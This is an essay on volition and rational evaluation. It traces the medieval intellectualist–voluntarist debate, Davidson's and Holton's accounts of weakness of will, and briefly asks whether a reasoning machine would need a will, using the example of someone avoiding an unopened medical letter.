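# Volition and rational evaluation: whether choosing needs more than reasoning, and whether a rational machine would have a will

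## What volition is, and how it differs from judging what is best

Volition is the capacity to settle on, start and sustain an action or a train of thought. The word also covers a single exercise of that capacity, such as the one that gets a person out of bed on a cold morning. Philosophers have long disagreed about how volition relates to rational evaluation, which means using facts and reasons to work out what is true or which option is best. On one view, a person who has finished evaluating only has to move. On another, the person still has to choose, which is different in kind from reaching a conclusion.

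### A letter and five steps

A person is holding an unopened letter with the results of a medical test. They know that reading it now would be best, because if the news is bad, treatment should start soon, and if it is good, a week of worry is over. They may open it, or they may decide to put it off until Monday. They may also make no decision, glance at the rest of the post, notice the electricity bill, and an hour later have left the letter under a magazine.

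The letter-holder's case is not unusual. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies and six further datasets, with more than half a million participants, and estimated that about 30% avoided medical information or were likely to. That figure includes both people who think they ought to know, as the letter-holder does, and people who think they are better off not knowing. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that the results leave out a gene associated with Alzheimer's disease. If Watson judged that ignorance was best, his choice agreed with his judgment, whereas the letter-holder can judge that it is best to know and still choose not to find out.

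Between holding the letter and having read it there are five steps:

1. *Attending.* The person keeps the letter, and what hangs on it, in mind.
2. *Evaluating.* They set the considerations against each other: early treatment, dread, the guests arriving in an hour.
3. *Judging what is best.* They conclude that reading it now beats waiting. The result is a belief.
4. *Settling on an option.* They decide to read it now. The result is an intention.
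5. *Starting and sustaining the act.* They tear the envelope, and keep going past the first paragraph to the numbers.

Steps two to five follow, with slightly different labels, the scheme in the philosopher Richard Holton's lecture notes *Free Will V* (2009), which separ

 deliberating, "deciding that", "deciding to" and acting. Deciding *that* an act is best and deciding *to* do it sound similar, and much of the dispute is over whether they are one event or two. On internalist accounts, which hold that a sincere judgment about what is best already carries the motivation to act on it, Holton thinks deciding to act is just deciding that the act is best. Externalist accounts keep the two separate, but he then finds it puzzling why anyone who already believes an act is best, as the letter-holder does about reading, would want a further step at which they could still go wrong.

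The philosopher John Searle also finds breaks later in the process. Tuomela (2002), reviewing Searle's *Rationality in Action*, describes three "gaps": between reasons and decision, between decision and the start of the act, and between the start and its completion. A person can decide to open the letter and then not move, or open it and stop reading at the letterhead. Searle's claim is about experience: people do not normally feel that one stage is enough to cause the next. Tuomela answers that when an action succeeds, the person's whole state of mind, including the intention, was a sufficient cause in that instance, so the gap people feel may not be a gap in the causes.

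Attending comes first because the other steps need it, but it can also fail later, after the decision. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* (Jaaniste, Mohammed and Cowan, 2025), a review of how parents handle bad news about a sick child, distinguishes behavioral avoidance, such as not opening a letter, from cognitive avoidance, where the person does not attend to the source of the information. A person can also choose to drift. *The neural basis of meta-volition*, a neuroscience paper, describes a power to "choose not to choose" by deliberately letting surrounding events determine what one does. Leaving the letter under the magazine could therefore be a lapse or a deliberate choice, and an onlooker might not be able to tell which.

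The five steps also don't all occur every time, or always in that order. In *Intention*, Mele (2005) gives the example of unlocking his office door in the morning. He intends to unlock it, but the intention comes from habit, not from a decision. Holton argues that judgment often comes after choice, or that each influences the other. A person finds an option appealing and imagines taking it, their view of its merits changes, and the change strengthens or weakens their choice.

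### Where philosophers have placed the will

Different thinkers have located the will at nearly every step. For the novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand, the basic choice is the choice to focus, which is part of attending. Thomas Hobbes, whom Holton quotes, compared a person to a scale and the options to weights, and called the resulting inclination the will. On this view, willing is just the outcome of evaluating. Löwe (2021), in *The Judgment of Choice*, reads Thomas Aquinas as holding that the judgment itself is free, because it is up to us whether we assent to it. Holton places choice at the step where we settle on what to do, and many neuroscientists look for volition at the start of movement.

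On some accounts, the will directs both deliberation and action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* traces one such model from the ancients through Aquinas and Descartes. In this model, the intellect presents options as good in some respect, and the will, an appetite for the good, can command the body to move or the intellect to consider something.

Roskies (2010), in *How Does Neuroscience Affect Our Conception of Volition?*, found no uncontroversial concept of volition in philosophy or the sciences. She sorted the brain research into five strands: initiation of action, intention, decision, inhibition and control, and the feeling of being the one who acts. Two researchers who both report on "volition" may therefore have measured different things.

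### Desire, intention, volition, consciousness

A desire is a pull toward some act or outcome. People have many desires at once, and these can conflict. An intention is a state of being settled on a plan. In Mele's example of the difference, Ed has been insulted and wants to retaliate more than he wants to refrain. Going by his past behavior, he even expects that he probably will retaliate. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he does not yet intend to. Similarly, the letter-holder could want above all to put the envelope in a drawer, and half expect to do it, but still be undecided.

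Some philosophers do not accept that this makes intention a separate state, and have tried to build it out of desires and beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman rejects this reduction because, he argues, people are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance on what they will do. A settled plan does things that a desire does not. According to Mele, it ends practical reasoning, helps people coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, and then starts, guides and sustains the act.

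People cannot form intentions on demand, though. In a thought experiment by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who tonight *intends* to drink a mild toxin tomorrow. The billionaire pays in the morning, before the time for drinking, so people can get the money without drinking the toxin. Most people would judge it best to have that intention, yet it seems they cannot form it, since they know that tomorrow they will have no reason to drink. Mele offers a cautious explanation, that nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do. So judging that an intention would be good to have does not produce it, and apparently trying to form it doesn't either.

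Volition differs from intention in being active. Bayne (2024), in *Against Unconscious Volition*, points out that intentions, like beliefs, persist while a person sleeps or thinks of other things, whereas a volition exists only while it is influencing thought or behavior. A person who decides on Friday to read a letter on Monday has the intention all weekend, but will need a volition to open it on Monday. A volition can also fail to become an action, as in William James's case of a man who tries to raise his arm, and believes he has, while something holds the arm down.

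Other writers define volition differently. In *The Neurocognitive Bases of Human Volition*, Haggard (2019) defines it as a capacity for endogenous action, meaning action that originates inside the agent, and sets aside control over thoughts because movements are easier to measure. This definition excludes the letter-holder's effort to bring their attention back to the envelope. In his influential theory of free will, Harry Frankfurt uses "volition" for any desire that moves a person all the way to action, which makes volition a kind of desire.

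Whether volitions must be conscious is a separate question. Bayne calls a mental state conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and he lists three positions. Alfred Mele and David Rosenthal think volitions can be conscious or unconscious, Peter Carruthers comes close to the view that they are never conscious, and Bayne himself thinks they always are. Part of his case rests on anarchic hand syndrome, in which brain damage leaves one of a patient's hands pursuing goals that the patient disowns. The hand may lift a cup of tea to the lips when the patient knows the tea is scalding. Bayne denies that this is even an unconscious volition, because the sight of the cup drives the movement and nothing the patient believes or intends can stop it. He contrasts the patient with a dieter reaching for a doughnut, who will stop on hearing that it is poisoned. Whether or not his argument succeeds,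 defining volition as conscious would settle his disagreement with Carruthers by definition.

### Free will, determinism and compatibilism

Free will is the kind of control over one's choices that, many philosophers hold, moral responsibility requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) speaks of "a significant kind of control over one's actions" and treats the nature of that control as the point in dispute. Volition is a more modest notion, which means settling on an act, starting it and keeping it up. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone brainwashes a woman called Allison in her sleep so that she wakes up wanting to walk her dog, and she decides to walk it and goes out. The encyclopedia denies that her decision arises from her free will, but she still exercises volition.

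Writers often conflate volition and free will. *Circular causality in volition*, a recent modeling paper, defines volition as a conscious act of choosing that is "closely tied" to the notion of free will. By contrast, Galen Strawson calls free will a topic "best discussed without reference to the will" in an encyclopedia article excerpted on The Information Philosopher's *Galen Strawson on Free Will*.

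Determinism is the thesis that earlier conditions, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that happens. It does not imply that anyone could predict the future, or that a person's *beliefs and desires* fix what they choose. Holton thinks most compatibilists have gone wrong on the second point. Something else, such as the state of a person's neurons, might fix their choice even if their prior beliefs and desires do not.

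Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two worries that compatibilists must answer. If the remote past and the laws of nature fix what the letter-holder does, the letter-holder seems unable to have done otherwise, and the ultimate source of the act seems to lie outside them, before their birth. Some compatibilists reply that people can have the ability to do otherwise even if determinism is true, while others reply that responsibility doesn't require that ability.

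### Three strengths of the faculty claim

A faculty is a power of the mind, so the claim that choice needs "a faculty beyond reasoning" can mean at least three things. An argument for one of them may not support the others.

In the most ambitious version, the will is a separate power that originates acts. The medieval philosopher John Duns Scotus held that nothing other than the will is the total cause of its activity, and in the eighteenth century Thomas Reid held that a free choice must have the person as its cause. On this view, two people could have the same reasons and reach the same judgment about the letter, yet one could open it and the other not, without any earlier difference between them to explain it.

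A more moderate version makes volition a distinct function that a person could lose while keeping their judgment. Speech is a function of this kind, since a stroke can damage it and leave much of a person's understanding intact. Someone who had lost volition might sincerely and correctly say that reading the letter now would be best, have no stronger wish to do otherwise, and still not begin. Such a function could be entirely physical and deterministic. Holton's position is a version of this view. In *The Act of Choice*, he argues that choice is an action in its own right, that prior beliefs and desires do not determine it, and that a compatibilist can accept all of this. Volition may also be several functions. After listing the features that scientists and philosophers attach to volition, Haggard wonders "whether there is a single mental factor of volition at all".

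On the most deflationary view, "the will" is only a way of speaking about reasoning that ends in action. *On the Nature of Volition*, a Victorian paper, takes this view of simple voluntary acts, which it says involve no special faculty of will, only sensation or appetite working together with conscious intelligence. The underlying thought, as Vierkant (2017) states it in *Choice in a two systems world*, is that if choosing is all about weighing reasons, there seems to be no room for an additional act of choice.

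A patient who judged well but could not start acting would be evidence against the deflationary version, at least for starting actions. This would not support the existence of an originating power, because the part that failed need not be able to begin things from nothing.

### Two questions about machines

Whether a machine *could* have volition is a separate question from whether it *must* have volition if it reasons. Imagine a program that takes in the facts about the letter, works through them, prints that reading it now would be best, and stops. The first question is whether someone could add whatever would make the program settle on an option and carry it through. The second is whether working through the facts already required the program to settle on something, such as which consideration to take up next or when to stop. Someone can consistently hold that a machine could have volition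 and that reasoning doesn't require it.

Discussions of machines are often about free will rather than volition. "When Do Robots Have Free Will?", a chapter by Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall in a volume by Feltz, Missal and Sims, examines how people's attributions of consciousness relate to their attributions of free will. Aquinas, too, wrote about free will when he said that "wherever there is intellect, there is free will". This is a stronger claim than that anything with intellect must have volition.

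The three versions of the faculty claim have different implications for the two questions. If "will" is only a name for reasoning that ends in action, then a machine whose reasoning ends in action fully has a will, and the program that prints its verdict and stops has none. If volition is a distinct function, engineers might build a reasoning machine with or without it, unless reasoning depends on it. If volition is a power that originates acts, deciding whether a machine has it would first require an account of what it takes for anything, including a person, to have such a power.

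## Whether the will must follow reason: Aquinas, Scotus and Ockham

In the late thirteenth century, theologians at the University of Paris argued over whether a person who has judged an option best can still turn it down. Historians use "intellectualism" for the view that the will follows what the intellect judges best, and "voluntarism" for the view that the will can reject it. They usually call Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) an intellectualist and John Duns Scotus (1265/66–1308) and William of Ockham (1287–1347) voluntarists, though they disagree about how well "intellectualist" fits Aquinas.

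### How the will became a power of its own

Aristotle held that people act when reason identifies something as good and a desire for it follows. He may not have had a concept of the will. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, scholars still dispute whether his "rational wish" is the same as the will. Augustine gave the will a much larger role. He concluded from his boyhood theft of some pears, and from the Christian story of angels who rebelled against God, that the will can choose what the intellect rejects and that nothing except the will causes its willing.

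Medieval thinkers took both men as authorities. Translations of Aristotle began to reach Western Europe in the twelfth century, and Hoffmann, in *Free Will and the Rebel Angels in Medieval Philosophy*, describes a "psychological turn" that followed, beginning in the 1220s. Theologians, who had mostly discussed free will in connection with sin, began to ask which powers of the soul make free action possible and how those powers work together.

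Aquinas distinguished these powers, or faculties, by their objects. The object of sight is color, that of the intellect is truth, and that of the will is good. He also separated the will from sense appetite, which is desire for particular things the senses perceive, as when a dog smells a piece of meat and wants it. Through the will, a person can also want things the senses can't perceive, such as health or justice, and can want a particular thing because it fits a general idea of what is good. Aquinas therefore called the will "intellectual appetite", and held that every being with an intellect also has a will.

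Aquinas thought that intellect and will were distinct from the essence of the soul. According to Friedman and Löwe (2025), in *Henry of Ghent (d. 1293), Quodlibet III, q. 14 (excerpts)*, his younger contemporary Henry of Ghent denied this and held that the soul *is* its powers "through its essence". Yet Henry gave the will far more independence from reason than Aquinas did. So a philosopher can believe in a very independent will without believing that it is a separate part of the soul. Although "the will chooses" is a useful shorthand, Hoffmann notes that both sides agreed that, strictly speaking, it is the person who acts, by means of intellect and will.

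### Aquinas: exercise and specification

Aquinas holds that people want happiness by nature, not by choice, and want other things for its sake. By happiness he means a complete good that lacks nothing. In *Of The Manner In Which The Will Is Moved* (*Summa theologiae* I-II, question 10), he argues that choice has to start from an end that the person simply wants, just as a proof has to start from principles that the reasoner simply sees to be true.

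Happiness is too general to act on, so the intellect has to present particular things as good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the process with Fifi LaRue, a character created by the novelist Ralph McInerny. On a bad day, Fifi sees a travel poster, thinks how nice Rome would be, and wishes to go. Nothing stands in the way, so she forms the intention to go. She is content to take either a bus or a taxi to the airport, but the bus would be crowded, so she judges the taxi better, chooses it, and raises her arm to hail one.

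Aquinas's full analysis of such a case has as many as twelve steps, alternating between acts of intellect and acts of will, though he didn't suppose that people consciously go through them all. Daniel Westberg, a modern interpreter, groups the main steps into intention, decision and execution, and thinks intellect and will work together in each. On his reading, Fifi's judging the taxi better and her choosing it are one decision, which gets its content from the intellect and its pull from the will, so she faces no further question about whether to follow her judgment. This reading combines what Holton calls deciding *that* and deciding *to*.

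In *Whether the will is moved by the intellect?*, an article of the *Summa* (online at CCEL), Aquinas explains how the will and the intellect can each move the other. He distinguishes a power's *exercise*, which is whether it acts at all, from its *specification*, which is what object its act is about. With sight, exercise is whether a person sees, and specification is whether they see white or black. The will moves the intellect to exercise, since people study geometry because they want to. The intellect specifies what the will wants by showing it something good. Aquinas compares the will to the leader of an army, who aims at the good of the whole and so gives orders to captains who each look after one company. Similarly, the will aims at good in general, and knowing the truth is one good among others.

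The distinction lets Aquinas answer in two parts whether an object can force the will. As to exercise, no object can, because whatever the object, "it is in man's power not to think of it". Even if it is obvious that the unopened medical letter should be read now, the person holding it can think about something else, and then they do not actually will to read it.

As to specification, only perfect happiness compels the will. Aquinas again compares the will to sight. Eyes turned toward something colored all over must see it, but if only part of it is colored, they can rest on the other part. In the same way, the will must want something that is good from every point of view "if it wills anything at all", since it cannot want the opposite. Only perfect happiness is good in this way. Every other good lacks something, and a person can consider it with that lack in view. Reading the letter is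 good because it can lead to early treatment and bad because it will probably end a peaceful evening, so a person can approve it or set it aside.

Passions affect the will by changing how things look. Fear can make a person judge that waiting is sensible when they would judge otherwise if calm. In extreme cases, Aquinas thinks, rage or desire removes the use of reason altogether, and then, as in an animal, no will is at work. In less extreme cases, part of the person's reason stays free, and they can resist.

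Aquinas also considers whether the intellect and the will could move each other without end. The objection, in CCEL's *Whether the will moves the intellect?*, is that people can will only what they understand, so someone who thinks because they will to think must already have understood thinking as worth willing. If that understanding also needed an act of will, the series would go back forever. Aquinas answers that it stops at the intellect, because every act of will needs a thought before it, but not every thought needs a prior act of will. He traces the beginning of human thinking to a higher intellect, God.

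A person can accept the first part of this answer without the theology. A letter landing on the doormat can start a train of thought that nobody decided to start. But whether the source is God or the postman, the person does not control the thought that begins the series, and it remains unclear how much control they have over what comes of it. (Modern critics of the will press a different regress, in which each act of will needs another act of will behind it.)

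### The condemnations of 1270 and 1277

According to Hoffmann, the Aristotelian account of choice alarmed some theologians for two reasons. First, if people always choose what seems most worth choosing, and do not control what seems so, they do not appear to control their choices. Second, if every bad choice comes from a faulty judgment, sin seems to be a miscalculation, which nobody makes on purpose.

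In December 1270 the bishop of Paris, Stephen Tempier, condemned thirteen propositions and excommunicated anyone who knowingly taught them. Two concern the will. In the translation in UC Davis' *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241*, one is "that the will of man wills or chooses from necessity", and the other is that free will is a passive power, which appetite moves necessarily.

On March 7, 1277, Tempier went much further and prohibited 219 theses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277*, anyone who had taught or listened to them had seven days to come forward or face excommunication. Williams, in *John Duns Scotus*, counts sixteen theses about the will and its freedom, including the thesis that the will "cannot abstain from that which reason dictates". Henry of Ghent sat on the commission of theologians that advised the bishop.

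Tempier named no one, referring only to certain scholars in the faculty of arts, and historians still argue about whom he meant. Siger of Brabant and Boethius of Dacia are the usual candidates, but when Roland Hissette searched their known works and three anonymous texts from the faculty, he could trace only 79 of the 219 theses to these sources with any degree of probability. Aquinas had taught theology, not arts, and had died three years before the condemnation. But John Wippel has argued against Hissette that some of the theses came from Aquinas's writings, and Williams finds the case convincing.

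The two camps had split before the second condemnation. *Intellectualism and Voluntarism*, a survey of the period, dates a clear divide to the early 1270s, when theologians began to ask whether free decision rests on reason or on will. The condemnation made the intellectualist answer risky to teach but did not refute it. In 1285 the Parisian masters of theology even conceded the proposition "if reason is right, then the will is also right", which sounds close to what Tempier had prohibited. After that, voluntarists also had to explain an official text that was awkward for their view.

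### Henry of Ghent: the master and the lamp

Henry of Ghent, in *Henry of Ghent on the Primacy of the Will*, shares Aquinas's premise that a power concerned with a universal end moves the powers concerned with particular ends. He draws the stronger conclusion that the will is the first mover in "the whole kingdom of the soul" and moves itself. In his view, the will commands reason to deliberate, determines when and about what it deliberates, and can make it stop.

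Henry considered the objection that whatever gives directions must rank above whatever receives them. He answered that a lord directs a servant by authority, but a servant can also direct his master, by walking ahead with a lamp at night so that the master does not stumble. Henry held that reason directs the will only as the servant does, and that the will can dismiss reason as a master can dismiss a servant.

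This comparison reflects an argument about control that *Voluntarism and the Condemnation of Intellectualism* (Hoffmann 2020) puts at the core of Henry's theory. Henry argues that the intellect does not control its own acts, so if people control anything they do, that control must come from the will. He infers that the will can choose even against the intellect's judgment of what is best to choose. The known object is only a *causa sine qua non*, a condition without which the will could not act, just as the master could not find his way without the lamp.

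A self-moving will conflicts with Aristotle's principle that whatever moves is moved by something else. Henry replied that the principle holds only for material powers. He thought that the more perfect a thing is, the less distinction there is in it between mover and moved, with matter moving nothing, God being pure activity, and the will ranking just below God. In 1286, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry of Ghent*, he added a "power for moving", by which the will already "virtually" contains the act it is about to produce. This is the weakest part of his theory. The ranking of beings, if one accepts it, might explain why the will is an exception, but it does not explain how the will gets from not willing to willing. The added power does little more than name that ability.

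He dealt with the proposition of 1285 more neatly. He said that right reason and right will occur together, but that reason does not cause the will to be right.

Srdoc's (2024) thesis comparing Henry with Aquinas sets out to refine the traditional picture of the two as adversaries. Both think that the will starts and stops our thinking, and that nobody can will what they do not know. But Henry, unlike Aquinas, thinks that a person who has deliberated and reached a verdict can choose the opposite while still having that verdict in view.

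### Scotus: natural powers and the will

Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris, divided powers by how they act. A natural power must act whenever the conditions are right, as fire burns dry wood. The will can act or refrain even in the same conditions. Scotus uses this contrast in an argument about happiness in *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*. Nature and will have "an opposite mode of acting", so if the will wants its ultimate end freely, it cannot want that end by natural necessity.

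By this test the intellect is a natural power. Someone who follows a proof and sees that it works cannot decide to remain unconvinced. González Ginocchio and Lecón (2022), in *Praxis, libertad y afecciones*, point out that Scotus calls only the will a "rational" power, meaning a free one. A power can be natural in Scotus's sense without being bodily or unthinking, so a perfect reasoner would be as natural as a fire.

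Scotus thought Aquinas gave the will too little freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, Aquinas seems to give a person different options only at different times. The intellect presents one thing as good now, and the person wills it, but later the intellect may present another. Scotus wanted both options to be open at once, so that at the very moment the letter-holder wills to leave the letter closed, they could instead will to open it.

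Scotus also held that the will has two basic inclinations. The affection for the advantageous draws a person toward their own happiness. The affection for justice draws them toward what is right, or toward loving things for their own goodness, whether or not this makes the person happy. On the encyclopedia's reading, Aquinas meant only the first inclination by "the will". Scotus thought that a will with only this inclination could be neither free nor properly moral, because it could pursue only its own good.

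Scotus held that the will can respond to an option by wanting it, rejecting it, or doing neither. He accepted that nobody can reject happiness, but insisted that a person can refrain from wanting it, even when they see the perfect good clearly. Aquinas had said that the will necessarily holds to the good in that situation.

In another part of the *Ordinatio*, quoted by González Ginocchio and Lecón, Scotus describes what happens after someone chooses against their own correct judgment. Because remorse is unpleasant, the will turns the intellect away from that judgment and toward plausible or sophistical arguments for the other side, or toward something unrelated. If the person has adopted a bad end, the will also makes the intellect work out the means, and with practice the person becomes good at it. Scotus calls this acquired skill *stultitia*, foolishness. The letter-holder fits this description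 if they decide not to read the letter, become absorbed in the electricity bill, and by evening have found four plausible reasons to wait until Monday.

If Scotus is right, people sometimes choose first and form the faulty judgment afterward. This weakens one natural argument for intellectualism, that people who act badly very often have bad reasons to offer, so faulty judgment seems to have produced the act. The bad reasons alone do not show whether the judgment or the choice came first.

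### Ockham: willing against happiness

Aquinas and Scotus both held that nobody can will to be unhappy, but Ockham disagreed. Pasnau, in *Voluntarism and the Self in Piers Plowman*, quotes Ockham's statement that "the will is not naturally inclined to its ultimate end", and his claim that a person can reject this end even while judging that it is the ultimate end.

Pasnau explains that if the will can reject the end on which all the other ends depend, it can reject anything that reason recommends. This is because a practical judgment is about how to get what someone wants, so it can move only a person who wants that end. "Read the letter, because early treatment will give you a longer life" does not move someone who does not want a longer life. On Ockham's view, reason and acquired virtues still influence the will, but the will itself is the final explanation of why it chooses one thing over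 another.

It is harder to say whether anyone has ever willed unhappiness as such. A man who ruins his own life out of guilt may think he deserves it, and getting what one deserves is a kind of good, so Aquinas could accept that case. Ockham needs a case in which the person sees nothing good in the misery. It is hard to describe such a person without making them sound insane, and an insane person's choice would be a poor example of a free one.

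### Knowing wrongdoing and unexplained choice

Medieval theologians had an unusually clear test case in the rebel angels. According to the standard account, God created all the angels good, with excellent intellects and no bodily passions or bad habits, yet some of them rebelled with their first free decision. Hoffmann compares how theologians used this story to a modern thought experiment, since it removes nearly everything that might excuse a bad choice and leaves only intellect and will.

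The intellectualists Hoffmann studies hold that a bad choice requires error, ignorance or inattention. This is plausible for a tired or frightened human being, but for an angel, inattention is the only likely cause. If the angel could not help overlooking something, it is hard to see why it deserved punishment. If it could have paid attention, then something like a choice came before the mistake, and the mistake cannot explain that choice.

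Voluntarists can say that the rebel angels saw clearly and chose badly, but they must then explain why some angels rebelled and others did not. Scotus can say that Lucifer, who wanted to be God's equal, acted on the affection for the advantageous, while the loyal angels acted on the affection for justice. But all the angels had both affections, and nothing further explains why one prevailed in Lucifer and the other in the loyal angels.

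Scotus accepted this kind of result for God, whose free choices he thought have some reasons behind them but never a complete explanation. A critic will object that an unexplained choice looks like an accident, and that people have no more control over their accidents than over their miscalculations. Scotus can reply, using his division of powers, that demanding a sufficient cause for the choice treats the will as if it were a natural power like fire. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that there are powers of the kind he describes, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that.

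Hoffmann thinks the two sides were closer on this point than their labels suggest. He argues that all the medieval thinkers he studies, including Aquinas, held or at least implicitly conceded that knowledge and judgment never fully explain a free choice. In an earlier paper, *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, he reads Aquinas as holding that every angel acted for a reason, but that nothing fully explains why some acted for an inadequate one. If that is right, anyone who wants free choice to be more than the result of what looked best must accept that it is partly unexplained, and voluntarists only admit this more openly. But most of the thinkers in Hoffmann's study still thought that something always goes wrong in a wrongdoer's thinking, even if it is not the whole cause.

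Intellectualism has a different difficulty with ordinary people. The letter-holder sincerely says that it would be best to read the letter now, and then goes to bed. Modern philosophers discuss such cases as weakness of will. An intellectualist can answer that the person's *last* judgment, when they turned off the light, was that sleep was better. That may be true, but if "last judgment" just means whichever judgment the person acted on, no behavior could count against the theory. To be informative, the theory needs some independent sign that the person changed their mind.

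### How intellectualist was Aquinas?

Many readers, from Aquinas's own time to the present, have thought that his theory leaves people without control, because practical judgments cause our choices and we do not control those judgments. Hoffmann and Michon reject this interpretation in *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* (2017). They argue that Aquinas thought moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise, and that he denied every kind of determinism, including determinism by the intellect. Hoffmann still classes Aquinas as an intellectualist in his book, but he uses the word for theories that explain free action mainly by the intellect, and someone can hold such a theory without believing that the intellect's judgments are fixed in advance.

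Pasnau thinks that Aquinas's medieval critics caricatured him as saying that the will simply approves whatever the intellect judges best. In Aquinas's account, it may seem best to keep deliberating or to think about something else, and the will gives these commands. But each command follows an earlier judgment, which may itself have resulted from an earlier choice to deliberate, and so on back through the person's life. Pasnau concludes that calling the overall position intellectualist is somewhat misleading, but that Aquinas certainly does not put the will above the intellect as the voluntarists do.

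When Fifi compared the bus with the taxi, she noticed that the bus would be crowded. Had she cared more about money, she might have noticed that it was cheap, and taken it. Aquinas says that her judgment is free because neither option is perfect, so her reason can dwell on the merits or the defects of each. But something has to explain why she dwelt on the crowd and not on the fare. If her existing cares and earlier judgments explain it, then her choice goes back to thoughts and inclinations that she never chose, and the critics have a point. If nothing settled it in advance, and she could have kept the fare in mind with exactly the same history, then Aquinas has the open alternatives that Scotus thought his account lacked. These alternatives concern what Fifi attends to while she is still judging, whereas Scotus also wanted alternatives to remain after she has judged.

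## Acting against one's judgment, and choosing when reasons are tied

Scotus thought that a person who has finished judging can still choose either option. Two ordinary experiences make this plausible. People sometimes judge one option best and take another, and they sometimes have to choose when they can't judge any option best. Hieronymi (2009), in *The Will as Reason*, rejects the idea of a will over and above reason, but she agrees that these experiences give the idea much of its credibility.

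### Davidson's three principles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) uses two cases to show that we expect people's overall judgment of what is better to guide their actions, in a way that a judgment about price need not. Julie knows that a week in Paris costs more than a week in Peoria, and nobody is puzzled when she goes to Paris. Joseph is harder to understand, because he is convinced that one option is better all things considered and freely takes the other.

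In a 1970 paper, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?", the philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain that connection without making Joseph impossible. He started, as *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* sets out, from three principles that all look true but seem inconsistent:

- If a person wants to do *x* more than *y*, and believes they are free to do either, then they will intentionally do *x* if they intentionally do either.
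- If a person judges that it would be better to do *x* than *y*, then they want to do *x* more than *y*.
- There are incontinent actions.

Davidson calls weak-willed actions "incontinent." A person acts incontinently when they do something intentionally, believe that an alternative is open to them, and judge that the alternative would be better, all things considered.

The person with the unopened medical letter judges that reading it now would be better than waiting. If people want an option more when they judge it better, this person wants to read the letter more than they want to wait. If people also do what they want more, this person will read it. But they put it in a drawer on purpose.

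One solution is to deny that this ever happens. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that people who don't do what they say they ought to do either can't do it or don't mean what they say. Perhaps terror makes the letter-holder unable to open the envelope, or perhaps "I ought to read it" only reports what their doctor would say. Both happen, but J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." He described taking two portions of an ice cream dessert at a college dinner, where there was one portion per person, without raving or snatching.

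Davidson kept all three principles by separating two kinds of judgment. While deliberating, a person makes conditional judgments, such as "in light of the chance of early treatment, reading is better" and "in light of the guests arriving in an hour, waiting is better". They can hold both without contradiction, so neither commits them to a conclusion. Davidson argued that such a judgment stays conditional however many considerations it includes, even if it is "in light of everything I know, reading is better". The encyclopedia compares this person to a detective who sees that the whole body of evidence points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard is guilty.

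An unconditional judgment drops the opening clause, leaving only the claim that reading is better. Davidson's principle about wanting applies only to unconditional judgments, whereas incontinence requires only the conditional one. So the letter-holder can see that everything they know favors reading, yet put the letter away without ever concluding that reading is better. Davidson considers this irrational because it breaks what he calls the principle of continence, that people should do what they judge best on all the available relevant reasons, but the letter-holder has not contradicted themselves.

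On Davidson's account, the letter-holder lacks only one more judgment, so the account doesn't need a will. Many later philosophers think this misdescribes some people, such as Sam in Michael Bratman's example, who is well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he doesn't think so, and says, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't really drawn the conclusion he has just stated, and the main evidence for this is that Sam is drinking. The intellectualist appeal to a person's "last judgment" had the same weakness.

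*Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* (1980) argues that Davidson only rephrased the problem, and that he should have given up the principle that people who judge one option better also want it more. Alfred Mele gives a reason to think the principle is false. Rewards that seem near can move people out of proportion to the value they place on them, and a quiet evening is much nearer than the benefits of early treatment. This explanation also needs no will, only a desire stronger than the person thinks it should be. But if a desire the letter-holder disowns overpowers them, it is hard to say why they are weak rather than compelled.

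### Holton: giving up a resolution

Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is giving up one's intentions too easily, and that philosophers have instead been studying a different failure, acting against one's judgment, which he calls akrasia. The intentions that matter are resolutions, which people form to hold out against inclinations they expect to feel later. A review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition of weakness as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution in response to those inclinations.

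Suppose the letter-holder knew they would be frightened, and resolved on Friday to open the letter the moment it arrived. When it arrives on Monday, they are frightened and put it in the drawer. If fear has by then persuaded them that waiting is wiser, Davidson's definition no longer fits them, because their action agrees with their current judgment, but Holton still counts them as weak. If they had never resolved to open the letter, they could act against their judgment without being weak in Holton's sense. And if they put the letter aside because a child has just fallen down the stairs, they have revised their plan for a good reason.

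Alison McIntyre gives another reason to look at resolutions. If acting against one's judgment were the only serious fault, people could escape criticism by talking themselves into a new judgment. But the person who puts the letter away and admits that this is a mistake seems, if anything, more rational than the one who invents four reasons for waiting.

Holton went too far, however, in claiming that his account captures what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. *What in the world is weakness of will?* calls that claim rash, although it accepts his distinction and suggests that the two failures usually occur together. His account also doesn't solve Davidson's puzzle, since someone holding a letter who never made a resolution can still judge that reading it is best and not read it.

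Holton thinks people keep resolutions by using a faculty of willpower, and that the effort they feel is the effort of refusing to reconsider. On Monday the letter-holder needs to avoid reopening a question they settled on Friday, rather than find another argument for reading the letter.

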